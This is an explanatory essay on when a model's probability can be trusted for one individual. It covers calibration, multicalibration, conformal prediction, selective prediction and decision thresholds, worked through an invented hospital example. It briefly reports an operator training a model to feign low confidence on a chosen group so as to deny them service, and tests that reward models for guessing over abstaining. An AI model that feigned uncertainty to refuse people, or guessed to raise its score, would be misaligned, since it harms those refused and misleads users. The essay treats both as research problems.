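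Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects people who regard probabilities as degrees of belief as well as those who define them as frequencies. Versions of every major interpretation of probability face it, and the versions that avoid it provide no guidance on what to believe. For instance, a theory that permits any consistent set of beliefs allows the doctor to choose 58 or 97 per cent, but provides no reason why either should guide treatment. Hájek proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. The woman then has one probability given the drug and another given her sister's illness, and neither is *the* probability. He accepts that the practical question of which condition to use remains.

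*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar reply to the philosopher Fuller. It argues that calling the number a credence (a person's degree of belief) instead of a physical tendency in the patient does not help, because we still have to know which objective facts should constrain the credence.

### Whether individual probabilities exist

Dawid asks what it means to speak of "the risk" that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. An insurer can match Sam with people of the same age, sex, diet and habits, and work out what share of them died within a year. Dawid calls this share an individualised risk because it still describes a group, whereas an individual risk would belong to Sam alone.

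Dawid sees no clear reason why the frequency should settle down as the insurer adds more facts, and little evidence that it does. If it did, its final value could be taken as Sam's true risk. Evidence that it settles would be hard to collect, since every added fact leaves fewer people who match Sam, until only Sam is left. Enough detail might even turn the probability into 0 or 1, as with a coin toss, where someone who knew the position and motion of every molecule in the coin and in the thumb that tosses it might be able to predict the result.

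Dawid then works in the opposite direction, starting with a forecaster who gives a probability for each case, by any method, and a tester who compares these probabilities with the outcomes. In a town where it rains every second day, a forecaster who always gives 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated. But she fails if the tester checks only the odd-numbered days, when it always rains. A stricter tester can use anything the forecaster knew to choose which days to check, such as Tuesdays that followed two days of rain.

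Dawid proved that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass every test of this kind, their forecasts must get closer together as cases accumulate. Group frequencies therefore almost determine the probability for each case, without the need to choose a reference class.

The theorem helps the doctor less than it seems to. It concerns an infinite sequence of cases, so a forecaster could change the probabilities for any finite number of patients, including this woman, and still pass every test. No general method produces forecasts that are sure to pass. The probabilities also depend on the information the forecasters share, so the doctor cannot use the theorem to decide which facts to include.

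Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. In his view, someone assessing a prisoner for parole should consider everything known about him and others, and state the odds at which they would bet on another violent act. Other people can then check that assessor's earlier forecasts against what happened. If those forecasts did well, people have some reason to rely on the new one. Dawid offers this as an informal analogy with his theorem, not a consequence of it.

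On this view, to rely on the 90 per cent, the doctor needs evidence from the classifier's record and must also judge that the classifier has left out nothing important about the woman. Calibration tests can provide only the evidence about the record.

### Making a model right for many groups

Since a hospital cannot collect statistics on a class of one, it can try to make the scores right for many overlapping groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced this idea under the name multicalibration. In Roth and Tolbert's version, a model is consistent with a group S, to within a tolerance ε, if

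|average score in S − share of S with the disease| ≤ ε

A model is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is consistent with every one of them. The model's own scores can help to define a group, as in "patients taking the drug whose score is 90 per cent", so the definition can include the ordinary calibration test. Developers can reach multicalibration by correcting an existing model:

1. Look for a group in which the average score and the observed frequency differ by more than ε.
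2. Shift every score in that group by the difference.
3. Repeat until no such group remains.

In the example, the scores of patients taking the drug fall from 0.90 to 0.58, and the others rise to 0.98. Each correction lowers the Brier score, the average squared error, by the group's share of the population times the square of the gap. Among the 1,000 patients, the correction for those taking the drug lowers it by 0.2 × 0.32², or about 0.02. The Brier score starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so if every group contains at least a share μ of the population and every corrected gap is at least ε, there can be at most 1/(με²) corrections.

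This multicalibration procedure improves accuracy as well as calibration. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, which doubles when the number of groups rises from a thousand to a million. The size of the rarest group matters much more, because the hospital needs enough cases in that group to estimate a frequency.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* shows that the corrected model needs to be only slightly more complicated than the descriptions of the groups, but finding the groups that need correction may take a long time. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, think there is probably no fast algorithm if the collection includes every group that a small computation can pick out. They also note that multicalibration cannot protect groups defined by facts missing from the data.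 The hospital would have to record who takes the drug before anyone could correct the scores.

Multicalibration also does not determine a single probability for the woman. It requires the model to be right on average for patients who take the drug and for patients with an affected sister. If only two patients belong to both groups, the model could give her almost any probability without changing either average.

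Dwork and colleagues generalised multicalibration in 2021 with a test called outcome indistinguishability. The tester takes a patient at random and produces either the patient's real outcome or a simulated one, which is "ill" with the probability the model gave. A distinguisher, an algorithm that sees the patient's data and the outcome y, then tries to recognise the real ones. The model passes if, for every distinguisher A in a chosen collection,

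|P(A accepts the real outcome) − P(A accepts the simulated outcome)| ≤ ε

The original classifier would fail this test. A distinguisher could accept only patients who take the drug and are healthy. The real 1,000 include 84 such patients, but simulating outcomes from the scores would produce about 20. If the distinguisher is also given the model's score for the patient, passing the test amounts to multicalibration for a matching collection of groups. Stricter versions add access to the model's scores on other patients, or to the model's code.

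Passing means that no distinguisher in the collection can refute the model's probabilities from the outcomes. Dwork and colleagues showed how to build models that pass at every level of access, but proved that the stricter levels can require much more computation. The guarantee depends on which distinguishers are in the collection. If a complicated rule fixes every patient's outcome in advance, and no distinguisher in the collection can compute the rule, a model that gives everyone 50 per cent may still pass.

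### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction takes a different approach, giving a list of possible answers instead of a refined probability. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, trace it to work by Gammerman, Vovk and their colleagues in the 1990s. To make the list contain the right disease 90 per cent of the time, for patients who may have any of four diseases, the hospital could proceed as follows:

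1. Train a classifier that gives each of the four diseases a probability.
2. Take 99 other patients whose diagnoses are already certain. These are the calibration set.
3. For each of the 99, calculate how surprising the true diagnosis was. A simple measure is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave it.
4. Put these 99 surprise scores in order and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.8.
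5. For a new patient, list every disease whose surprise score would be 0.8 or less, which means every disease with a probability of at least 20 per cent.

If the classifier gives a new patient probabilities of 5, 55, 10 and 30 per cent for diseases A, B, C and D, the list contains B and D.

The method works because the new patient's true diagnosis also has a surprise score, although nobody knows it yet. If the patients are exchangeable, this score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the list includes the true disease with probability 90/100. With n calibration patients and an error rate α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

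The guarantee holds even when the classifier is bad. A bad classifier produces higher surprise scores, which raise the cut-off and make the lists longer. Users therefore judge a conformal method mainly by how short its lists are.

The 90 per cent is an average over calibration sets as well as over new patients. If the hospital keeps using the same 99 patients for calibration, its long-run coverage will differ somewhat from 90 per cent. The standard deviation across calibration sets of that size is about 3 percentage points, and it would be smaller for larger sets.

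The theorem does not give a probability for an individual patient. In Bellotti and Zhao's example, a method working at a confidence level of 95 per cent outputs the set of B and D for a patient called John Smith, which they explain to mean "that the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". But a method could satisfy the same guarantee while ignoring the patient, by listing all four possible diseases for a random 95 per cent of patients and none for the rest. The probability that a patient's list contains the true disease would then be 100 per cent if the list is full and zero if it is empty.

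Less absurd methods can hide large differences too. Suppose the lists contain the true disease for every patient in a group that makes up four fifths of the population, but for only half of the remaining patients. The overall coverage is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The hospital can truthfully report 90 per cent coverage, even though for a fifth of its patients the list includes the disease only half the time.

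### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for every patient

If a method guarantees 90 per cent coverage for each exact combination of scan, blood results and age, whatever the distribution of patients and outcomes, its answers must be too broad to be useful. Vovk, Lei and Wasserman, and Barber and colleagues have proved versions of this theorem.

To see why, suppose a method has this guarantee. Scans and blood results vary so finely that the hospital's data contain nobody with exactly the woman's measurements. Now imagine a population identical to the real one, except that everyone whose measurements fall in a tiny region around hers has disease C. If the region is small enough, a sample from this population would almost certainly contain nobody from the region, so it could not be distinguished from a sample of the real population. In the imagined population, her list must contain C with a probability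 of at least 90 per cent. Since the method behaves the same way in both populations, her list must contain C just as often in the real one.

The same argument applies to A, B and D, so each of the four diseases must appear on her list with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The list therefore has at least 3.6 diseases on average. If the method instead predicts a number with no upper or lower limit, its interval must have infinite expected length.

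The theorem rules out a guarantee, and it leaves open how well a method does in practice. A hospital's lists might in fact come close to 90 per cent coverage for every patient, but nobody could promise this from the data alone. Several weaker guarantees survive:

- *Coverage for named groups.* The hospital can calibrate separately on 99 patients who take the drug and 99 who don't, and so guarantee 90 per cent in each group. It needs enough calibration patients for every group on its list.
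- *Coverage for every group above a certain size.* If lists miss the true disease for only 2 per cent of all patients, they can miss it for at most 10 per cent of any group that makes up a fifth of the population, because 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. This works for groups that nobody has thought of, but the lists get longer. To protect every group of 1 per cent, the hospital would need an overall coverage of 99.9 per cent. Barber and colleagues showed that no method can do much better than this unless someone restricts which groups count.
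- *Approximate coverage for individuals, under assumptions.* If patients with similar measurements have similar risks, data about her neighbours are informative about the woman, and coverage can approach 90 per cent for each patient as the data grow. Zhao and colleagues object that such assumptions are usually hard to verify, and that they help less as the number of measurements increases.

### Forecasts that include a dice roll

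Zhao and colleagues found a way to calibrate forecasts for individuals, at the cost of changing what calibration means. Their method predicts numbers, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The forecast for a patient x is a whole distribution, which we can write as a function H that gives the predicted probability of a stay no longer than y days. If the forecast is exactly right, the actual stay is equally likely to fall at any percentile of it. They therefore call a forecaster individually calibrated if, for every patient x,

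H[x](Y) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1

where Y is the patient's actual stay.

A forecaster that always gives the same patient the same distribution can meet this standard only if that distribution is exactly the true one. Zhao and colleagues also proved that no test on a finite amount of data can confirm that it is. The data contain at most one outcome for each exact set of measurements, which is too little to determine a distribution. The limits on conformal prediction have a similar cause.

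Their forecaster instead draws a random number r between 0 and 1 before each forecast, and is meant to produce a distribution in which the actual stay falls at percentile r. If r is 0.3, the forecast should be slightly too high, putting the true number of days at the 30th percentile, and if r is 0.8 it should be too low. Since r is random, the forecasts for any one patient are too high as often as too low. Developers can check this on ordinary data, because they need only one outcome per patient.

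In return, they get a guarantee for every large group, including groups that nobody named in advance. Suppose the calibration error is at most 0.02 for all but 1 per cent of patients. By a theorem in the paper, the error in any group containing at least a fifth of the patients is then at most 0.02 + 0.01/0.2, or 0.07. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a bank. If its credit forecasts are calibrated only on average, unqualified customers can discover that it overrates them and apply in large numbers. With perfect individual calibration, at most 25 per cent of the bank's approvals in their example go to unqualified customers, whoever applies.

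A forecaster that ignores the patient and puts every possible stay at percentile r is perfectly calibrated for each individual, so randomness alone is easy to achieve but useless. Zhao and colleagues therefore also reward forecasts that concentrate probability near the true value, which conflicts with the aim of calibration. On data about crime rates in different communities, the models with better calibration for groups gave vaguer forecasts. In the simulation, the bank using such models earned more from customers who exploited its mistakes but less from customers who applied at random. The method works best when the measurements almost determine the outcome, and it does not cover yes-or-no outcomes such as having a disease.

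A single forecast is also harder to act on because the 90 per cent for an individual is partly a frequency over the computer's own random draws. If the doctor runs the program again for the same patient, it gives a different interval. Averaging many runs removes this variation, but the result is no longer calibrated. The bank has a good reason to accept this, because it wants to be hard to exploit. But the doctor's patients are not trying to exploit the classifier, and the random draw adds nothing to what the doctor knows about them.

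### Equally good models that disagree about the same person

Developers could usually have trained many other models that do equally well on the test set, and some would give the woman a different score. This is called predictive multiplicity. It is the single-patient counterpart of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues studied.

Two equally accurate classifiers can still disagree about many people. If each is wrong about 5 per cent of patients, they can give different yes-or-no answers for up to 10 per cent, because they may make their mistakes on different people. This limit is twice the error rate, so it hardly constrains disagreement when error rates are high. Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured multiplicity in 2020 on records of whether defendants in Florida were arrested again. They found a model that was 1 per cent less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction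 for over 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, the prediction depended on the choice of model within that margin.

These results also count against the philosopher Buchholz's argument that neural networks may sometimes find the right reference class by themselves. Buchholz reasons that they can learn from very many features without overfitting. Roth and Tolbert reply that equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same individual, which would be odd if each had found the one correct class.

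In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) asks what such disagreement implies when people treat a model's output as a measurement. She trained two simple models to estimate air temperature from chemical and humidity sensors. The models shared some sensors, but each also used some that the other did not. On data from a later period, they had similar average errors, calibration and robustness to added noise, but the gap between their readings changed systematically with the temperature.

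Žliobaitė points out that engineers would regard such a pattern in ordinary thermometers as a fault, not as noise. She concludes that neither model's output should be called a measurement, although both may still be useful for prediction. The experiment is small, with two models whose sensors she chose for the demonstration, and she shows the disagreement in a graph without giving a rate. The models also had different information, so by Dawid's reasoning both could be making good use of what they had. The study still adds a case from real sensors to the evidence that models can pass the same tests without being interchangeable.

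Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic. With Scott Weinstein, they proved in 2023 that if two models disagree often enough, ordinary data can be used to show that at least one of them is wrong and to improve it. Suppose one model gives a group of patients an average score of 90 per cent, and another gives them 60 per cent. The hospital collects outcomes for the group and finds that 62 per cent are ill. The first model's scores are 28 points too high on average, so the hospital can lower them by that amount for this group. If 75 per cent had been ill, both models would have needed correcting.

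The general procedure treats disagreement as a new reference class:

1. Find the patients for whom the two scores differ by more than ε. If these are less than a share ε of all patients, stop.
2. Separate the patients who get the higher score from model 1 from those who get it from model 2, and take the larger group. It contains at least a share ε/2 of all patients.
3. Compare both models' average scores in this group with the observed frequency. The averages differ by more than ε, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than ε/2.
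4. Correct that model's scores in the group, as for multicalibration, and start again.

Each correction lowers the Brier score by at least (ε/2)² × ε/2, or ε³/8, so the process must end. Roth and Tolbert give an example in which the models start with Brier scores of at most 0.1 and finish within 5 percentage points of each other for 95 per cent of patients. Leaving out constant factors, reaching that agreement takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 labelled cases. The number of cases needed does not depend on how complicated the models are or how many facts they use about each patient.

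This answers a serious objection to using such models at all, which is that the choice between equally good ones is arbitrary. If two models disagree about many patients, a hospital with enough data can improve them until they mostly agree. Roth and Tolbert rightly stress that everyone should prefer the improved versions, but they concede that the problem remains for a single individual.

This woman may be among the patients on whom the corrected models still differ. Even if the models agree about her, both could be wrong. Two models with no information about the drug could both give 90 per cent to all 1,000 patients, and the procedure would leave them unchanged.

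Small remaining differences can also matter, because actions often depend on a threshold. If the hospital treats everyone with a score of at least 90 per cent, a model that gives the woman 91 per cent and one that gives her 89 per cent agree to within the permitted 5 points, but only the first leads to treatment. Roth and Tolbert write that a hospital using their procedure need never choose between equally well-supported models that suggest substantially different actions, but their theorem is about probabilities rather than actions.

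## Can a model recognise the cases it should leave to someone else?

Even if a classifier's scores are not right for every patient, a hospital can let it decline doubtful cases and pass them to a doctor. Researchers call this selective prediction, or abstention. It is the field's most direct attempt to separate the individual outputs people can use from those they should not. It usually reduces errors, because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. But the guarantees cover only the average error among the cases a model answers, and some of its most confident answers are still wrong.

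### Chow's rule

In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs c. If the most probable answer has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore answer when 1 − p is no more than c, or

p ≥ 1 − c

If one wrong diagnosis is as bad as ten unnecessary uses of the slower test, c is 0.1 and the classifier should answer only when p is at least 90 per cent. With two possible answers, the more probable one never falls below 50 per cent, so there is no reason to abstain if c is 0.5 or more.

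In the rule, p is the true probability given all the information the classifier has about the patient, so extra information can change the decision. Of the 1,000 patients with a score of 90 per cent, 200 take the drug that distorts blood results. With c at 0.1, labelling all 1,000 "diseased" gives a loss of 100, one for each healthy patient, and so does abstaining on all of them. If the hospital records who takes the drug, the classifier can abstain on those 200, for a loss of 20, and label the rest "diseased". It then makes 16 mistakes, so the total loss is 36.

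People often cannot say what c, the cost of abstaining, should be. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) ask how anyone would set this cost for disengaging a car's autopilot. They let the user choose an acceptable error rate instead.

### Error against the share of cases answered

A selective classifier answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Two numbers describe the result:

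share answered = P(the model answers)

selective error = P(the answer is wrong | the model answers)

Researchers call the first number "coverage", but it has nothing to do with the coverage of conformal prediction.

Varying the confidence threshold gives a curve of a classifier's error against the share of cases it answers. Suppose a classifier diagnoses ten patients, and we rank the diagnoses from most to least confident. The fifth, ninth and tenth are wrong. The classifier's error is 30 per cent if it answers all ten cases, 12.5 per cent if it answers the top eight, 20 per cent if it answers the top five, and zero if it answers the top four. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error, but going from eight answers to five raises it here, because the classifier drops three right answers and keeps a wrong one.

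*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with a perfect ordering, which puts every right answer before every wrong one. With that ordering, a classifier with 70 per cent accuracy could answer 70 per cent of cases without a mistake. The classifier in the example would get all of its first five answers right instead of four.

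### Guarantees for the accepted cases

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method turns a target error rate into a threshold:

1. Rank a set of labelled cases, which the developers did not use in training, by the model's confidence.
2. Try a threshold and count the mistakes among the cases above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate at which so few mistakes would be very unlikely.
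4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

For a target r* and a small probability δ, the method ensures that

P(selective error > r*) < δ

provided the labelled cases are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones. The probability is over the luck of which labelled cases the developers happened to collect. A low target needs plenty of them. With δ at 0.001, even a threshold that lets through 500 cases and no mistakes supports a bound of only about 1.4 per cent.

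The method worked well on familiar images. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of about 93.5 per cent. With a target error rate of 1 per cent, the network classified 78.6 per cent of new test images and got 0.92 per cent of those wrong. With a target of 5 per cent, it classified 96 per cent and got 4.86 per cent of those wrong. The network's ordinary confidence was a good enough score for choosing which images to classify. On ImageNet, when the network classified 60 per cent of images, choosing them by ordinary confidence gave an error rate of 10 per cent, compared with more than 20 per cent for Monte Carlo dropout.

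*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends conformal prediction to other kinds of loss. Suppose patients may have several diseases at once, and the loss is the share of a patient's diseases that the classifier's list leaves out. A more cautious setting gives longer lists, which can only reduce this loss. With n labelled patients and a target α, the method picks the least cautious setting for which

(total loss of the n patients + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

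The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new patient. With 99 labelled patients and α at 0.1, the total loss on the labelled patients can be at most 9. If all the patients are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new patient is then at most α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, as with conformal prediction, this expectation averages over the labelled patients as well as the new one.

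The original method requires that more caution never increases the loss, which fails for abstention, as the ten patients show. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves a weaker guarantee for this case:

P(right | the model answers) ≥ 1 − α − 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K] / (n + 1)

Here K measures how unstable the threshold is, as the largest number of places it moves in the confidence ranking when we leave out one case. If α is 0.1, n is 999 and K averages 5, the guaranteed accuracy is 89.1 per cent instead of 90. Angelopoulos expects K to be small for models that rank cases reasonably well, and suggests estimating it by resampling the labelled data.

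These guarantees all concern averages, so they can hide differences between groups, as marginal coverage can. If the hospital's classifier accepts 10,000 patients with an error rate of 1 per cent, all 100 mistakes could fall among 200 who take the drug. The only fact about the woman that the guarantee takes into account is that the classifier accepted her case.

### When the alternative is a person who also makes mistakes

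Chow's rule gives every abstention the same cost, as if whoever receives the case did equally well on all of them. Learning to defer drops this assumption. If h(x) is the person's probability of error on case x, and a is the cost of asking, the system should pass the case on when

h(x) + a < 1 − p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the model's answer is right. The person's expected error plus the cost of asking has replaced c, so the threshold differs from case to case.

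Suppose the classifier is 90 per cent confident, a consultant would be wrong about 5 per cent of such patients, and the penalty for asking is 0.02. The system should ask, since 0.05 plus 0.02 is less than 0.10. On a blurred scan the classifier might be only 70 per cent confident, but if the consultant would be wrong 40 per cent of the time, the system should keep the case. The rule assigns each case to whichever of the two would handle it better, even if neither answer is good enough to act on. A hospital would need a separate rule for ordering another scan.

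Estimating h(x) is difficult because developers usually have the expert's answers for only a small sample of cases, as Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) point out in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*. The expert may also be inconsistent, or may know things the model does not, such as the result of another test. Developers can improve the combined performance of the model and expert by training the model and the deferral rule together, because the model need not be good at the cases it will leave to the expert.

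The person's error rate may also depend on what the system displays. Ruggieri and Pugnana found only one study of how selective prediction affects human decisions, by Bondi and colleagues in 2022. Participants did better when the system showed them that it was deferring but did not show its own prediction. This fits the evidence that readers trust models' answers too much, but one study is a weak basis for designing a hospital's screen.

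### What goes wrong

Rabanser and Papernot give five reasons why a model falls short of a perfect ordering: some outcomes are partly chance, the model may be too simple, its confidence may rank cases badly, there may be too little data to set the threshold, and there may be practical problems such as distribution shift. A perfect ordering is a harsh standard where outcomes involve chance, since nobody could know in advance which of several identical-looking patients is ill.

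Their most useful finding is that temperature scaling barely affects how a model ranks cases, so it hardly changes the curve. Developers often recalibrate a model in the hope of better abstention, but better ranking needs new information, for example from corrections that take account of the patient's features or from several models. In his thesis, Rabanser gets some of the benefit of several models from a single training run by saving versions of the model as it trains and checking how much their answers to a case disagree.

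Abstention can also make a model less fair while improving its average performance. For example, a classifier might learn to associate images from a portable scanner with disease because staff mostly use that scanner on very ill patients. It would then make confident but wrong predictions about healthy people scanned on it.

| | Accuracy if it answers everyone | Number answered with a threshold | Accuracy among those |
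|---|---|---|---|
| 900 typical patients | 95 per cent | 800 | 99 per cent |
| 100 atypical patients | 60 per cent | 50 | 50 per cent |
| All 1,000 | 91.5 per cent | 850 | 96.1 per cent |

The average improves by almost five points, but the gap between the groups grows from 35 points to 49. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real models in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They call it insidious because selective classification can seem to work well until someone checks the accuracy of each group. Selective classification worked better on models that were equally accurate for all groups before any abstention. According to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), Jones and colleagues trained such models using group distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss.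 To use this method, developers must usually know who belongs to which group, so in the invented hospital someone would first have to suspect the scanner.

A confidence threshold also works poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish ambiguity rejection, which declines cases near the boundary between two answers, from novelty rejection, which declines cases unlike the training data. A scan from a new machine can be far from the boundary and unlike anything in the training set, so the classifier may label it wrongly with high confidence. Novelty rejection requires a separate detector. One medical system, for instance, declines to make predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

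Rabanser's thesis describes how an operator can deliberately train a model to be unconfident about a chosen group, and so refuse them service while overall accuracy stays high. A lender could leave some applicants waiting indefinitely and blame the model's uncertainty. Rabanser proposes an audit that looks for unusually low confidence on a reference dataset, together with a cryptographic proof that the operator is using the audited model. The audit can find the manipulation only if the reference data include people like those the operator targeted.

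### A test with a target fixed in advance

Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the test results can easily make abstention look better than it is. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) avoided this by preregistering most of the study, which meant fixing the procedure, the data split and the error target before the main analysis. It tested Laya Typed-Decisions, a small open model that chooses between set answers to questions about office work, such as whether to pay an invoice or hold it. The plan was to accept answers above a threshold and escalate the rest, with an error rate of at most 10 per cent among accepted answers.

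The test data had 400 cases with five decisions each. Nandakishore used half of the cases to correct the model's confidence and choose the lowest threshold that met the target, then tested this threshold once on the other half. In a second track, Nandakishore retrained the model, set the threshold on 240 separate cases and tested it on all 400. The scheme missed its target in both tests.

| | Released model | Retrained model |
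|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Error among accepted answers, cases used to set the threshold | 9.16 per cent | 8.66 per cent |
| Error among accepted answers, new cases | 13.99 per cent | 10.28 per cent |
| Share of new decisions accepted | 67.2 per cent | 58.4 per cent |
| Gain in accuracy over random escalation | 6.5 points | 7.6 points |

The first miss is clear, since the 95 per cent interval for the error is 11.4 to 16.9 per cent. The second could be due to chance, since its interval is 8.6 to 12.4 per cent. The gains over random escalation are solid in both tracks, so the model's confidence did help to identify its mistakes.

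A later analysis traced the first miss to the fitting procedure. Nandakishore had used the same decisions to correct the confidence and choose the threshold, and the correction was flexible enough to overfit them. The correction pushed many of the known mistakes below the threshold but could not do the same for new ones. Correcting the confidence with a single temperature instead would have given an error of 10.0 per cent on the new cases, with 59.8 per cent of decisions accepted.

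The scheme also had no safety margin, because it compared the target with the measured error rather than an upper bound on the error. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method uses an upper bound, so their theorem still stands, though the miss shows how easily a reasonable-looking procedure can fall short. When Nandakishore tried an upper bound afterwards, the threshold rose to 0.80 and the error fell to 10.1 per cent, but the model then answered only 53.4 per cent of decisions.

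Some errors would have passed any confidence threshold. In the first track, 26 of the 177 accepted decisions about security incidents were wrong, and the model had given one of these errors a confidence of 100 per cent. When Nandakishore removed the message thread from customer-service cases, accuracy fell by 47 points, from 80 to 33 per cent, but average confidence fell by only 11.

The released model did even worse on a different task, checking 120 claims against short documents. It judged 61.7 per cent of them correctly. At every threshold Nandakishore tried, it either left all the claims unanswered or got more than 10 per cent of its answers wrong.

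Nandakishore ran this small study alone, using language-model agents to carry out the experiments. Another language model supplied the "right" answers in the main test, so an error there means a disagreement with that model. These limits make the exact rates hard to apply elsewhere, but they do not explain the difference between the two halves of the data, since both use the same kind of label.

### Tests that reward guessing

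Language models can abstain by saying that they do not know. Most tests discourage this by giving it no more credit than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore tend to get models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

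p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. Answering at 80 per cent earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and answering at 70 per cent loses 0.2. This is Chow's rule with c equal to 1 − t, except that the test tells the model what abstaining costs.

The scoring changes the incentive to guess, but a model can respond well only if it can estimate p. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself at least a 75 per cent chance of solving each of 17 of the open mathematics problems that Khaitan and colleagues put to it, and solved four. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it would have scored 4 − 39 = −35 by attempting those 17, and zero by declining them all. Training a model on such scores might improve its estimates and also make it more likely to abstain.

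Some questions have no right answer to estimate. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason step by step made them 24 per cent worse on average, though careful instructions helped. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the results illustrate the problem but may not match current systems.

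Results from 2026 depend heavily on the task. Li and colleagues tested a scheme in which Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, judges other models' answers and passes doubtful ones to a stronger and more expensive judge. Nandakishore reports that Jev kept 53.7 per cent of the cases at a threshold of 0.9, and that the combination retained about 99 per cent of the stronger judge's accuracy at roughly 60 per cent of its price. On three benchmarks, Jev's confidence separated its right judgements from its wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.745 and 0.869. On prose with no reference answer, the AUROC was 0.518, barely better than chance.

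## When does a reliable probability justify an action?

How high a probability must be before someone should act on it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a model's scores are calibrated and a doctor knows nothing else about the patient, decision theory gives a simple rule for weighing those mistakes, and no other rule based on the scores does better on average. But the rule can harm a recognisable group of patients, and acting on a prediction can change the predicted outcome. People also have to judge how serious each mistake is, because the model doesn't provide that information.

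### The threshold rule

Suppose that treating a sick patient does good worth B units and treating a healthy one does harm worth C, both compared with not treating. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain from treatment is

pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when

p > C/(C + B)

If C is 7 and B is 3 at the invented hospital, the threshold is 7/10, or 70 per cent. At a score of 90 per cent, the expected gain from treatment is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7, or 2 units, so the doctor should treat. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. With B still at 3, a probability above 25 per cent would be enough if C were 1, and even 90 per cent would be too low if C were more than 27.

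### What calibration guarantees

A doctor who applies this rule to calibrated scores does at least as well on average as with any other rule that uses only the scores. Simeone (2026) proves a general version of this in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. In the doctor's case, the proof groups patients by score. Among patients with a score of p, a share p are ill, so the model's estimate of their average gain from treatment, pB − (1 − p)C, is correct. The doctor therefore takes the better action at every score, and no other rule based only on the scores can produce a higher total gain.

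This makes a strong case that calibration is all a doctor needs. Leaving a patient untreated has consequences too, so the doctor can't avoid the risk of a mistake by ignoring the score. The woman who came in this morning may be one of the ten healthy patients in every hundred with her score, but any decision made without certainty could be wrong in the same way. A more cautious rule, such as treating only above 95 per cent, would give up 2 units for every patient with a score of 90. Someone who thinks this woman is a special case must have some information about her, and that information should lead to a better probability, to which the same rule applies.

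The guarantee is also useful to people with different priorities, because each user can put their own values of B and C into the rule without the developers needing to know them. And the hospital can predict how much good it will do before it treats anyone.

However, the theorem compares ways of using one set of scores and does not show that the scores are useful. With the calibrated but uninformative model that gives every patient a score of 30 per cent, the best rule is to treat nobody, which leaves 300 of every thousand patients sick and untreated.

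### The same rule for 800 patients and for 200

Of the 1,000 patients with a score of 90 per cent, 200 take the drug that distorts blood results. The doctor treats all 1,000 because their score is above the 70 per cent threshold.

| Patients with a score of 90 per cent | Ill | Healthy | Gain from treating all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 not taking the drug | 784 | 16 | 784 × 3 − 16 × 7 = 2,240 |
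| 200 taking the drug | 116 | 84 | 116 × 3 − 84 × 7 = −240 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 2,000 |

Treating everyone gains 2,000 units, the amount the hospital would have predicted from the scores. But it loses 240 units among the patients taking the drug, of whom only 58 per cent have the disease.

The theorem is still correct. A doctor who sees only the score cannot separate the two groups, and treating all 1,000 is better than treating none. But the theorem does not cover a doctor who can ask about medicines, because that doctor can use a rule based on more than the score. Treating only the 800 would gain 2,240 units. Asking all 1,000 patients is therefore worthwhile if the burden of asking is less than 0.24 units per patient, as it surely is for a short question. A doctor who does not ask follows the best rule for the scores but still makes a poor decision about the woman.

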